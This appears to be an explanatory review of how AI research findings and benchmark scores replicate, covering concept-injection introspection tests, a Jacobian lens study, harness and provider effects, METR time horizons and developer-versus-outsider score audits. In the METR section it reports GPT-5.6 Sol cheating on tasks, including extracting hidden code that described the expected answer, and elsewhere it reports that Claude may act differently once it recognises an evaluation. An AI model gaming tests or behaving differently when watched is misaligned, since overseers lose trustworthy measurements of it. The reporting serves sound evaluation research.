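| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often after a gaslight prompt as after a real injection. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced the original pattern, also labelled gaslight trials as injections. This version of the test is a little unfair because a model that detects the pressure in the prompt has no accurate way to report it, so Singh and colleagues added a third option, that someone had manipulated the prompt. With the main prompt, Llama 3.1 70B was close to chance at telling the two kinds of manipulation apart, and Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened.

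Llama 3.1 70B did slightly better with an alternative wording than the paper's conclusion that it failed suggests. Its answer was "injected" in 40.2% of trials with real injections and 17.3% of trials with gaslight prompts. Among only the trials in which its answer indicated some manipulation, the answer was "injected" for 52% of the real injections and 38% of the gaslight prompts. So it may have a weak ability to tell them apart, although the rates varied a lot between concepts.

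Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports could come from a general sensitivity to anything irregular. They object to calling this introspection in a strong sense, which requires a model to have a representation about another of its representations, such as "this thought did not arise normally", but they do not claim that the models lack introspection. Suppose an injection makes the activations unusually large, and large activations directly make the model more likely to write that its activations were altered. The model would then report injections correctly without monitoring itself in the strong sense.

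Lindsey's claim was more modest than the word "introspective" suggests. He wrote that the mechanism could be shallow and narrowly specialised, and that the model might recognise only that a thought is unusual in its context, as an anomaly detector would. Both sides can therefore agree that some models detect injections but disagree about whether this counts as introspective awareness. Better behavioural tests may not settle that question. Singh and colleagues call for evidence of a separate monitoring process inside the network, and see first steps towards such evidence in a 2026 paper on mechanisms by Macar, Lindsey and colleagues.

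### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's second finding depends on a tool for reading activations. A language model computes its logits, the raw scores for each token, by applying a fixed matrix, W_U, to the activations of its last layer. In a technique called the logit lens, researchers apply W_U directly to the activations of an earlier layer to find out what they represent. This works poorly in early layers, which may encode concepts differently from the last layer.

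In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues correct for that difference. They measure how a tiny change in h at layer ℓ and position t would change the final activations at that position and later ones. The answer is a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian. They average it over positions and over 1,000 texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t), for all t′ ≥ t

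They then apply this matrix before the usual output step:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result ranks the words that the activations would, on average, make the model more likely to output, now or later. The averaging is meant to remove effects that a concept might have on the output for reasons specific to a single text.

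The lens also gives every token its own direction in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as all positively weighted sums of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations at any layer.

The researchers tested whether the J-space affects the model's output by swapping concepts. Suppose Claude Sonnet 4.5 is asked to think of a sport and picks soccer without naming it, and its activations have a coordinate of 3 for "Soccer" and 0.5 for "Rugby". The researchers exchange the two numbers and leave the rest unchanged. In their example, the model then answers that it was thinking of rugby.

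The researchers also split each concept's vector into a part inside the J-space, which held only 6–7% of the vector's variance, and a part outside it. Swapping the inside parts brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside parts and 88% for swaps along the lens directions themselves.

In the same paper's concept injection test, researchers made Sonnet 4.5 begin its answer by claiming that it had detected a thought. By default, it guessed "elephant". When they injected a single J-space direction while the model read the question, but not while it answered, it named the corresponding concept in most trials. This result differs from the drop in concept mentions that Lederman and Mahowald saw in Qwen's later layers, but the two tests aren't equivalent, since forcing the model to claim detection doesn't test whether it would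 have noticed the injection.

### Claims about a workspace

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space with the global workspace in neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, most of the brain's processing is unconscious, and information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues report that Claude can put a concept into the J-space on request, uses the J-space for intermediate steps in reasoning, and can do much routine processing without it. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

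Anthropic collected three invited commentaries on the paper in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuroscientific theory of a global workspace, call the finding a landmark but point out differences from the brain. In people, information enters the workspace suddenly and all at once, and the paper's first draft had not shown that this happens in Claude. Anthropic then added an analysis in which ambiguous input led to one clear interpretation in the later layers, but Dehaene and Naccache still consider the question open.

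In the second commentary, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long say the case for a global workspace in Claude is inconclusive. They add that a workspace may not be enough for subjective experience, because theories based on people may leave out conditions that every human brain meets.

### What held on Qwen 3.6 27B

The third commentator, Neel Nanda, leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He read an advance draft and, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, built a Jacobian lens for the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B. They averaged over only 25 texts of 128 tokens because Anthropic's tests had shown that as few as ten work almost as well. Nanda reports that a coding agent with access to the paper did the work fairly well, though he recommends checking its results.

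| Test | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping the concept that the model is about to report | Weak but positive effect |
| Checking whether the layers fall into distinct bands | Similar bands, but less clear |
| Asking the model to hold a concept in mind | Moderate success |
| Concepts shared between languages | Replicated, for both reading and changing them |
| Recognising the intended word behind a typo | Replicated |
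| Associations between words | Poor scores, which Nanda counts as a success |
| Facts that need two steps | Weak effect with a simpler explanation |
| Planning a rhyme; arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda says he replicated the core claims. The table supports this for the claim that the lens can find concepts a model may later put into words. There is less evidence for what he calls the paper's most interesting claim, that models store intermediate steps of their reasoning in a kind of working memory.

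To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model may first work out "France" and then "Paris". If replacing "France" with another country changes the capital, the model seems to have used "France" as an intermediate step. But the directions for "France" and "Paris" may overlap because both relate to France. Replacing one would then partly replace the other, so the capital could change even without an intermediate step. In Claude, at the layers where Anthropic locates the workspace, swapping the country worked better than swapping the capital, which counts against the overlap explanation. In Qwen, swapping the final answer worked better throughout.

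Nanda also found the rhyming and arithmetic experiments on Claude compelling, but both failed on Qwen. So three of the tests he found most persuasive in the original did not provide the same evidence in his replication. He suggests that Qwen may be too weak, his two-step questions may have been too easy, or his team may have made mistakes. These explanations are all plausible, but he did not test them. The successful tests with languages and typos still provide some evidence for the broader claim, since he could not explain them by a direct effect on the next word.

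The researcher justified counting the associations as a success by noting that his dataset accepted only one right answer per question and that other relevant words ranked high when he looked at individual cases. But he gave this explanation after seeing the scores. Fixing a threshold or an answer list beforehand would have made the verdict more convincing.

Nanda's team also found that the lens picked up single Qwen tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean" on puns, lines of poetry and other ambiguous text, which the original paper had not reported. When the team steered the model away from these tokens, it recognised fewer puns and continued fewer rhymes. This is an early result from two hand-picked prompts for each kind of task, and removing the tokens instead of steering against them had little effect.

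Nanda is more doubtful about one use of the lens in safety tests. Gurnee and colleagues report that removing concepts such as "fake" from the J-space can make Claude behave harmfully in an evaluation where it otherwise doesn't, which they take as a sign that Claude had recognised the test. Nanda points out that the intervention may simply stop Claude from writing that the scenario is fake, and what Claude writes affects what it does next.

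### What a substitute model says about the original

How much a result in Qwen should change our view of Claude depends on how likely that result would be if the original finding were wrong. Bayes' rule states this as

odds afterwards = odds before × P(result | finding is real) / P(result | finding is an artefact)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a finding about Claude is equally likely to be real or an artefact of the experiment's design. If it is real, Qwen has a 60% chance of showing it too. If it is an artefact, Qwen still has a 50% chance, because the replicators used the same design. A success then raises our confidence that the finding is real only from 50% to 55%, and a failure lowers it to 44%. If the replicators add a control that an artefact would pass only 10% of the time, a success raises our confidence to 86%, and a failure lowers it to 31%.

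Repeating Lindsey's experiment on open models is therefore most useful for testing the claim that language models in general can detect injections. An error in Anthropic's code also becomes a less likely explanation for the original result, since Lederman and Mahowald built on an independent codebase. Results from open models provide little evidence about whether the detection rate for Opus 4.1 is really 20%.

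A flaw in an experiment's design applies more readily to Claude than a rate or a layer measured in another model. Lindsey's main experiment had no gaslight condition, so its results can't separate injections from other irregularities, regardless of the results in Llama. That flaw doesn't show how Claude would answer if the condition were included. Gemma's confusion doesn't show that Opus 4.1 would make the same mistake, just as Qwen's failure at arithmetic doesn't show that Sonnet 4.5 stores no intermediate results.

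Outsiders could run part of the missing test on Claude while Anthropic still offers the model, because a gaslight trial changes only the prompt. If Opus 4.1 often reported an injected thought in such trials, its successes in the original experiment would look more like general anomaly detection, an explanation that would become less likely if it never did. The full comparison also needs real injections with the same prompt, which only Anthropic can perform.

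A test on a substitute model can also fail because of that model's own limits. Nanda matched the difficulty of his questions to Qwen's abilities, but he still could not tell whether the rhyming test failed because of the lens or the model. Repeating the test on another open model of similar ability, or on a larger one, would help show which was responsible. His team built a lens for the larger Qwen3.5-397B in about an hour on eight graphics processors. They report reasonable results but say they did not check them very hard.

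### Replication before publication

Anthropic shared a draft, so readers could see an outside replication at the same time as the original claim. Nanda could publish his failures alongside his successes, and he could check whether his lens worked using tests from Anthropic's appendices. Anthropic also changed the paper before it came out in response to questions from Dehaene and Naccache, whereas critics of a finished paper usually have to hope for a second version.

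An invited replication has its own biases. Anthropic chose the commentators, and Nanda writes that he already suspected models have such a working memory, so he didn't need much evidence to be convinced. Working for a competitor may make him less inclined to favour Anthropic, but it doesn't remove their shared expectation about how models work. He also chose the experiments and judged the results himself, didn't publish a plan first, and mainly used one substitute model.

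He also had no access to Claude's activations. His commentary therefore independently tests the method and assesses Anthropic's evidence, but it doesn't independently confirm any measurement on Claude. Anthropic would have to let an outside group run its own code on the original model to do that, ideally with tests chosen before the group saw the company's results.

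## Re-running a capability evaluation

Outsiders can usually run even a closed model on the original test items to check the published score. But that score depends on many choices besides the model, and published results rarely describe them in full. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests new models on benchmarks (standard sets of test items), measured the effect of several of these choices. It used models from 2025, so the effects may differ for current ones.

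### The provider and the token limit

For a closed model, replicators need the exact version and the interface the original group used. For an open-weight model, they may also have to choose among several companies that host the same weights. Epoch AI tested several open models through different providers on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. According to The Decoder's description of Epoch AI's chart in *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% through the best of 15 providers and below 40% through two others.

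Much of this gap seems to come from how providers serve the model. Some rejected requests because too many arrived at once, and others returned empty or truncated answers. Epoch AI tried each question up to three times before counting an error as a wrong answer, so a score below 40% partly measures the reliability of the service. For its public leaderboard, Epoch AI normally resolves all errors before it reports a score. That policy would probably produce a much higher score for the same provider.

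Token limits can lower a score in the same way. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens to complete GPQA Diamond properly, and some providers allow fewer. If the limit cuts the model off before it states its answer, the harness marks the question wrong. Settings can also fail to reach the provider. One provider never received the instruction that sets gpt-oss's reasoning level, so all three levels performed the same.

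A single provider may offer more than one programming interface, and the choice of interface can affect a model's score. The Chinese company MiniMax reports a difference of 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, a test of agents that deal with a simulated user.

### Prompt and temperature

Epoch AI compared the GPQA Diamond code in four popular testing libraries and found that each worded the prompt differently. The libraries' default temperatures were 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%.

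The Decoder attributed this range to the configuration, but Epoch AI found that the differences were not statistically significant with only 198 questions. Scores also varied about as much when the implementation stayed the same. The range is therefore weak evidence that the prompt or the temperature matters on this test. Epoch AI adds that prompts had more influence on older models and still have more influence on agentic tasks.

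### Scaffold, tools and machine

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bugs from open-source Python projects. The model gets the code and a description of the bug, and hidden tests check its fix. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15.

Epoch AI considers a simple standard scaffold sufficient for comparing models, but recommends a leading product such as Claude Code for finding out how much a model can do. If replicators use a simple scaffold to check a score obtained with such a product, they will probably get a lower number, which would not show that the original score was wrong.

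The tools can also give a model access to the answers. The Decoder reports that a small model called IQuest-Coder beat much larger ones on SWE-bench because its test environment contained the project's full history, including the later fix. Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, hid the project history and blocked most network access when it reran SWE-bench Multilingual. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 9.1 points and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 lost 7.5, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one. Some of the drop may come from losing legitimate uses of the internet, and Cursor treats the difference only as a proxy for leakage. Still, a replicator who blocks access to the answers may change the ranking of models as well as their scores.

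Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the configuration of the computer that runs the tools can also change coding scores by several points. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which agents carry out tasks on a command line, scores differed by 6 points between the set-ups with the most and least resources, out of six tested, according to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026). Increasing resources to as much as three times the specified amount mainly prevented crashes, while further increases let agents solve tasks they had failed before. The Terminal-Bench team has since used Anthropic's method to set the time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0.

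If some tasks never run, the group has to decide whether to count them in the total. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure issues. Suppose a model solves 334 of the 477. Its score is 70.0% if the group leaves out the missing problems and 66.8% if it counts them as failures.

### Two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

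ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games that come without instructions. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% and published the results in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised a long history (which OpenAI calls compaction) instead of losing the oldest messages. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many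 output tokens.

ARC Prize, which runs the test, later tried both approaches on games it does not publish. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives the scores by reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction.

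| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best from each harness and come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, the gap between the harnesses is 35.9 points. Effort makes a large difference in the Standard harness, although the model did worse at low effort than with none. In the Provider Adapter, the scores are so close to 100% that effort can make little difference.

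The Standard score measures how well a model plays when it must write down anything it will need later, using the same interface as every other company's model. The Provider Adapter score measures how well it plays with its developer's own memory functions. OpenAI argues that the second setup is closer to how people use its models. It has a commercial interest in that view, since it recommends its own interface to developers, but ARC Prize confirmed in its own runs that the effect is large. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, and now plans to publish both scores.

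Comparing scores from different harnesses causes problems. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that same harness. Sol's 38.3% can't be compared with Astra's 99.9% either, because OpenAI measured it on the public games.

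Other models may gain as much from a different harness. Strands Agents, which makes software for running agents, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 in its own harness, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. Because the company is reporting on its own product, the result needs to be replicated independently.

### Repeated attempts and repeated runs

A group that gives a model several attempts at each item can average the results or award the point if any attempt succeeds. If the model has a chance p of solving an item on each independent attempt, the second rule gives it this chance over k attempts:

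P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each of five independent attempts, its expected average score is 30%, but its chance of succeeding at least once is 83%. Either measure is legitimate if the report states the scoring rule, but presenting the best of several complete runs as typical is not.

Repeated runs with the same settings can give very different scores. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran the model MiniMax-M2.7 23 times on LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tasks in which an agent has to find and use the right software tools. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points.

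The agent may take a different route in each run, and the scoring also varies. For every task, a language model writes a new list of criteria, and a second request to a language model judges the agent's work by that list. The same work can therefore pass in one run and fail in another. Vaghasiya and colleagues did not separate these two sources of noise, which would require grading the same saved transcripts several times.

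If each task were an independent draw with a 69.4% chance of success, the standard deviation of the score would be

√[0.694 × 0.306 / 95] = 4.7 points

Differences in difficulty between tasks would make it smaller still. The observed 5.4 points may mean that something, such as an unavailable tool, affected many tasks at once in some runs, but 23 runs are too few to tell.

With this much noise, two models' scores from single runs would have to differ by about 16 points to be statistically significant. Averaging ten runs of each model would reduce the required difference to about 5 points. So a replicator who runs LiveMCPBench once and gets 62% where the original group got 72% has learned very little about whether the original score was right.

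### Wrong verdicts and faulty items

Vaghasiya and colleagues also had three experts review 496 tasks from four tool-use benchmarks. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 tasks, or 18.5%. Disagreement was lowest on τ²-Bench, at 9.8%, and highest on LiveMCPBench, at 30.5%.

In one case, a customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the remaining ones cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the harness failed it because it was checking for "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. In another case, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent handed the conversation to a human without returning anything. The harness wrongly passed it because the unchanged database matched the answer key.

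The audit has some weaknesses. The team is promoting its own benchmark as a replacement. The audit also lists the flight task under the retail part of τ²-Bench, so its records may contain other mistakes.

Faulty items can survive much more careful checking. Three engineers had reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% had serious faults:

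- In 35.5% of the problems, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the fix. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the description had left out.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI picked problems that were hard for o3, so 59.4% is not the error rate of the whole benchmark. But the about 82 faulty problems it found make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. A model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

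A model can solve a faulty problem if it remembers the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the problem description left out, along with the software version that introduced it. All the models that OpenAI probed, from three companies, could reproduce details of some problems or fixes. A score on these problems may not replicate on newly written ones, because it partly measures exposure to the old problems.

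OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. NeuronFeed reports that OpenAI later audited that benchmark and found serious faults in about 30% of the 731 public tasks.

Epoch AI had a similar experience with FrontierMath, its collection of very difficult unpublished maths problems. A second review of a random sample found that about 1 problem in 20 needed correction. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed in June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), it addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left 338. The Epoch AI changelog lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, which matches the 42%. The first reviewers may have missed errors that only became visible once AI models could solve the problems.

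Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which summarises Epoch AI's posts, reports that scores rose on the corrected set but the ranking of the models stayed broadly similar. Comparisons between models therefore held up better than claims about how many problems a model could solve.

Replicators who use the corrected items may get a different score even if the model answers in the same way. To find out whether the difference comes from the model or the test, they can compare results on the items that are identical in both versions.

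### Three time horizons for one model

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, summarises their performance on software tasks as a time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In January, METR (2026) warned that this figure does not measure how long a model can work on its own.

METR (2026) detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had run with the same scaffold. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Sol's time horizon depends on how METR scores such attempts.

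| Cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | How often the model succeeds within the rules |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | How often it succeeds when it does not cheat |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | How often it gets a pass by any means |

The first row, METR's standard method, may understate the model's ability, because Sol might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on if it had been unable to cheat. Leaving out the cheating attempts avoids assuming that Sol would have failed, but it removes all the data for several informative long tasks, and the remaining attempts are not a random sample. The third method treats an exploit as the skill the task was meant to test, and its result is far outside the range the tasks can measure.

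METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It also believes that the wording of the prompt and the task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Another group could therefore follow the same scoring rule and still get a different time horizon because it worded its instructions differently. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR reports that this did not change its conclusions.)

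### New estimates from the same runs

METR doesn't read the time horizon directly from the results. For each model, it fits a curve that gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here h is the time horizon, the value of t at which the chance of success is one half, and β determines how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. On 3 March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in the fitting procedure, which had penalized large values of β and so made every curve too flat. The correction lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, although METR had not re-run any of them.

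The effect was largest for strong models because they succeed on most of the tasks in the collection, none of which takes a person more than about 30 hours. Their success rate falls to 50% near the longest tasks in the data, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

METR altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered record was strictly better than the real one, the time horizon fell from 12 to 9 hours, because occasional failures on easy tasks had been flattening the fitted curve.

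The choice of tasks had a larger effect. Excluding the tasks METR has made public lowered Opus 4.6's time horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from a few AI research tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the drop only reflects how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

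The human times are uncertain too. In January, METR (2026) had measured times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

METR's published intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction, account for the choice of tasks but not for errors in the human completion times. Most of the reasonable alternative analyses METR tried gave results within these intervals. Outsiders can test others without running a model, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to the raw data and analysis code. Two groups that publish different time horizons for the same model should first check whether they fitted the same curve to the same tasks.

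### What to record

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas et al., 2025) reviews 68 papers on how researchers report evaluations and proposes a short standard form for listing the benchmark, metric and prompting method behind each score. These details are often missing. In the paper's example for the open model Qwen3-4B-Base, the metric is marked as not available for 6 of 11 capability results.

The form has no separate fields for the provider, the scaffold or the machine, though these can change a score more than the prompt does. A fuller record should also include the individual answers. Epoch AI stores the prompt, response and score for each question in its own runs, so readers can check whether a low score came from wrong answers or empty ones.

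The following record would let another group repeat a run, provided it can get the model and the test items.

| Part of the run | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, provider, interface and date |
| Test | Version, list of items, and any items left out, with the reason |
| Prompt | Full text, including system instructions and worked examples |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, token limit, and how the harness handles a long history |
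| Scaffold and tools | Exact code version, available tools, and network access |
| Machine | Software environment, processor, memory and time limits |
| Attempts | Number per item, how they combine into a score, and the rule for retries |
| Scoring | Code, or the judge's exact version and prompt; rules for cheating, refusals and crashes |
| Results | Every output, tool call, grade and error message, for every run |
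| Analysis | Code, any weights given to items, margin of error, and spread between runs |

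## How far developers' scores agree with outside measurements

A score that a developer publishes for its own model is a first-party result, and one measured by anyone else is a third-party result. When both exist for the same model and test, comparing them is the easiest way to check the developer's claim. But a gap doesn't necessarily mean either party made a mistake, since they rarely use the same set-up.

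### The Evaluation Cards audit

The largest survey of how developers' scores compare with outside measurements is *Evaluation Cards* by Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), who merged leaderboards, developers' reports and other public sources into one database. In June 2026 it held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, contributed by 30 organisations.

Of the 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark, 98.2% had scores from only one party. In 181 cases, several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark, and in 94 of these (51.9%) the scores differed by more than 5% of the scale.

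The one party in the 98.2% figure is often an outsider that tests many models, so the figure doesn't mean that nobody checks developers' claims. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the database has only outside scores for 383 models, only the developer's score for 6, and both for 12. Outsiders had therefore tested two thirds of the 18 models with a developer's score. But MMLU-Pro is unusually popular. In the whole database, only 180 combinations of a model and a benchmark have both kinds of score.

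The audit also looked for the settings that another group would need to repeat each result. These were the temperature and the token limit, plus the harness and two further fields for tests of agents. At least one was missing for 96.5% of the results. Where both a developer and an outsider had reported a score, the developers' entries gave none of the basic settings, and the outsiders' entries gave 16.6% of them on average. These figures may overstate the problem, because some developers may have published settings that are missing from the database. But the audit's list leaves out settings such as the seed and the hardware, so even a complete entry might not be enough to repeat a result.

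### How the audit measured disagreement

For each model, benchmark and metric, Reuel and colleagues computed the spread of the reported scores as a share of the scale:

D = (highest score − lowest score) / (top of scale − bottom of scale)

They flagged a divergence if D, the difference between the reported scores, was above 0.05. For example, the website LLM Stats reports a score of 84.7% for GPT-5 on the maths test MATH-500, while Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, reports 98.9%. D is 0.142, well above the threshold.

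The 51.9% is not the rate at which developers and outsiders disagree. The formula in the paper's appendix defines a "party" as a type of reporter (developer, outsider or a collaboration) and averages the scores within each type. But the paper's examples compare one organisation with another. LLM Stats and Artificial Analysis are both outsiders, so the formula would average their scores and show no divergence between them.

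The divergence rate also depends heavily on the denominator. Of the roughly 900 model-benchmark pairs that more than one party reported, only 7.2% had a divergence, probably because most pairs had no metric that the audit could compare. The six models with divergent MMLU-Pro scores make up 4% of the 166 models that at least two organisations reported, but they would be half of the 12 models with scores from both the developer and an outsider.

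Some of the divergences are probably noise, because the threshold doesn't depend on the number of questions. On a test with 198 questions, two runs of the same model can differ by more than five points by chance. The spread also tends to grow with the number of organisations reporting scores. If eight organisations measure the same model with equal, normally distributed errors, the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores is about 2.5 times as large as with two. Near the top of the scale, the threshold can be too lenient. Scores of 94% and 99% would count as agreeing, although the first means six times as many errors.

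Other divergences may come from mismatched names. The audit used software to recognise different names for the same model, metric or benchmark. In a check of 200 names of each kind, it was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. Merging two different benchmarks can create a false divergence, while splitting one benchmark into two hides a pair of scores that should be compared. One of the paper's most striking examples is Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, with 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact. Meta released Llama 3.2 in sizes from 1 to 90 billion parameters, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

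### Which scores get measured twice

Even without these problems, the 51.9% might not apply to scores that only one party has measured, because organisations tend to choose well-known models and tests. Nineteen organisations report results for GPT-5, and MMLU-Pro alone seems to account for almost a fifth of the combinations with more than one reporter.

This selection could bias the rate in either direction. Popular tests often have standard harnesses, which should bring scores closer together. But outsiders may be more likely to repeat a test when a score looks suspicious, which would make disagreement more common among repeated scores. For tests of agents, 15.1% of the combinations have only a developer's score, compared with 0.8% for safety tests. Scaffolds and tools greatly affect agents' scores, so the missing outside measurements might show more disagreement than the existing ones.

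The database isn't a random sample of published scores either. It contains what volunteers contributed and what its software could collect, with too many English-language tests and large, recent models. A better estimate would need a random sample of developers' claims, which an outside group would then test. To estimate the rate of disagreement to within 10 percentage points, the group would need about

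n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 96 claims

An outside evaluator could test each claim once with the developer's settings and once with a standard set-up. The first test would show whether the reported score was right, and the second would show how much it depended on the developer's choices.

### How developers obtain their rivals' scores

A company releasing a model usually compares it with others, so its report may contain third-party results for rival models. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined where the comparison scores came from in a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models. For eight reports, the developers re-ran all the comparison models under one set-up. Another 22 reports contained some or all comparison scores copied from elsewhere, and the remaining ten fell into neither group.

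Copying another model's reported score saves money, and it may be the only option if that model isn't available. But the copied score may come from a different prompt or harness, so the comparison may partly measure differences in the test set-up. Re-running every model avoids this problem, and the Mistral 7B report did so with its own evaluation software. The comparison may still be unfair, since a company may have tuned the set-up to its own model and know less about how to get the best out of a rival's.

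Only eight of the 40 reports included a third-party evaluation. Outsiders may have tested more than eight of the models, because anyone can test an open-weight model after its release.

The 12 reports from 2025 and 2026 look similar. Four re-ran the comparison models, five copied scores, and two included a third-party evaluation. These numbers are too small to show a trend.

Two language models coded the reports, and a third settled their disagreements. On these three questions, the first two agreed in 82% to 93% of cases. A script checked that every quotation they gave appeared in the report, but no human has checked whether they interpreted it correctly. The sample left out models whose documentation doesn't link to a paper, so reporting across all open-weight models may be worse.

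### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

The best-known gap between a developer's score and an outside one is for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI demonstrated in December 2024. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, announced that o3 could solve over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, while every other model solved less than 2%. OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and Epoch AI measured its score on the benchmark at about 10%.

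In December, OpenAI had also published a lower score than the one that made headlines. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, Epoch AI's result matched this lower bound.

OpenAI, Epoch AI and others have offered several explanations for the gap:

- **More computation.** Chen said that OpenAI got over 25% with "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model could do a lot of work on each problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists this as a possible cause. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised its token limit tenfold because models were increasingly running out. The limit is now one million tokens, so it was probably about 100,000 when Epoch AI tested o3.
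- **A better scaffold.** OpenAI may have used more powerful internal software to run the model.
- **A different model.** Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised* reports that Wenda Zhou of OpenAI described the released version as optimised for cost and everyday use, unlike the one in the demonstration.
- **Different problems.** OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290.

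The change in the problem set is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If o3 solved 25% of the 180 problems, it solved 45. If the later set included all 180 and o3 failed the other 110, it would still have scored 45/290, or 15.5%, compared with the 10% that Epoch AI measured.

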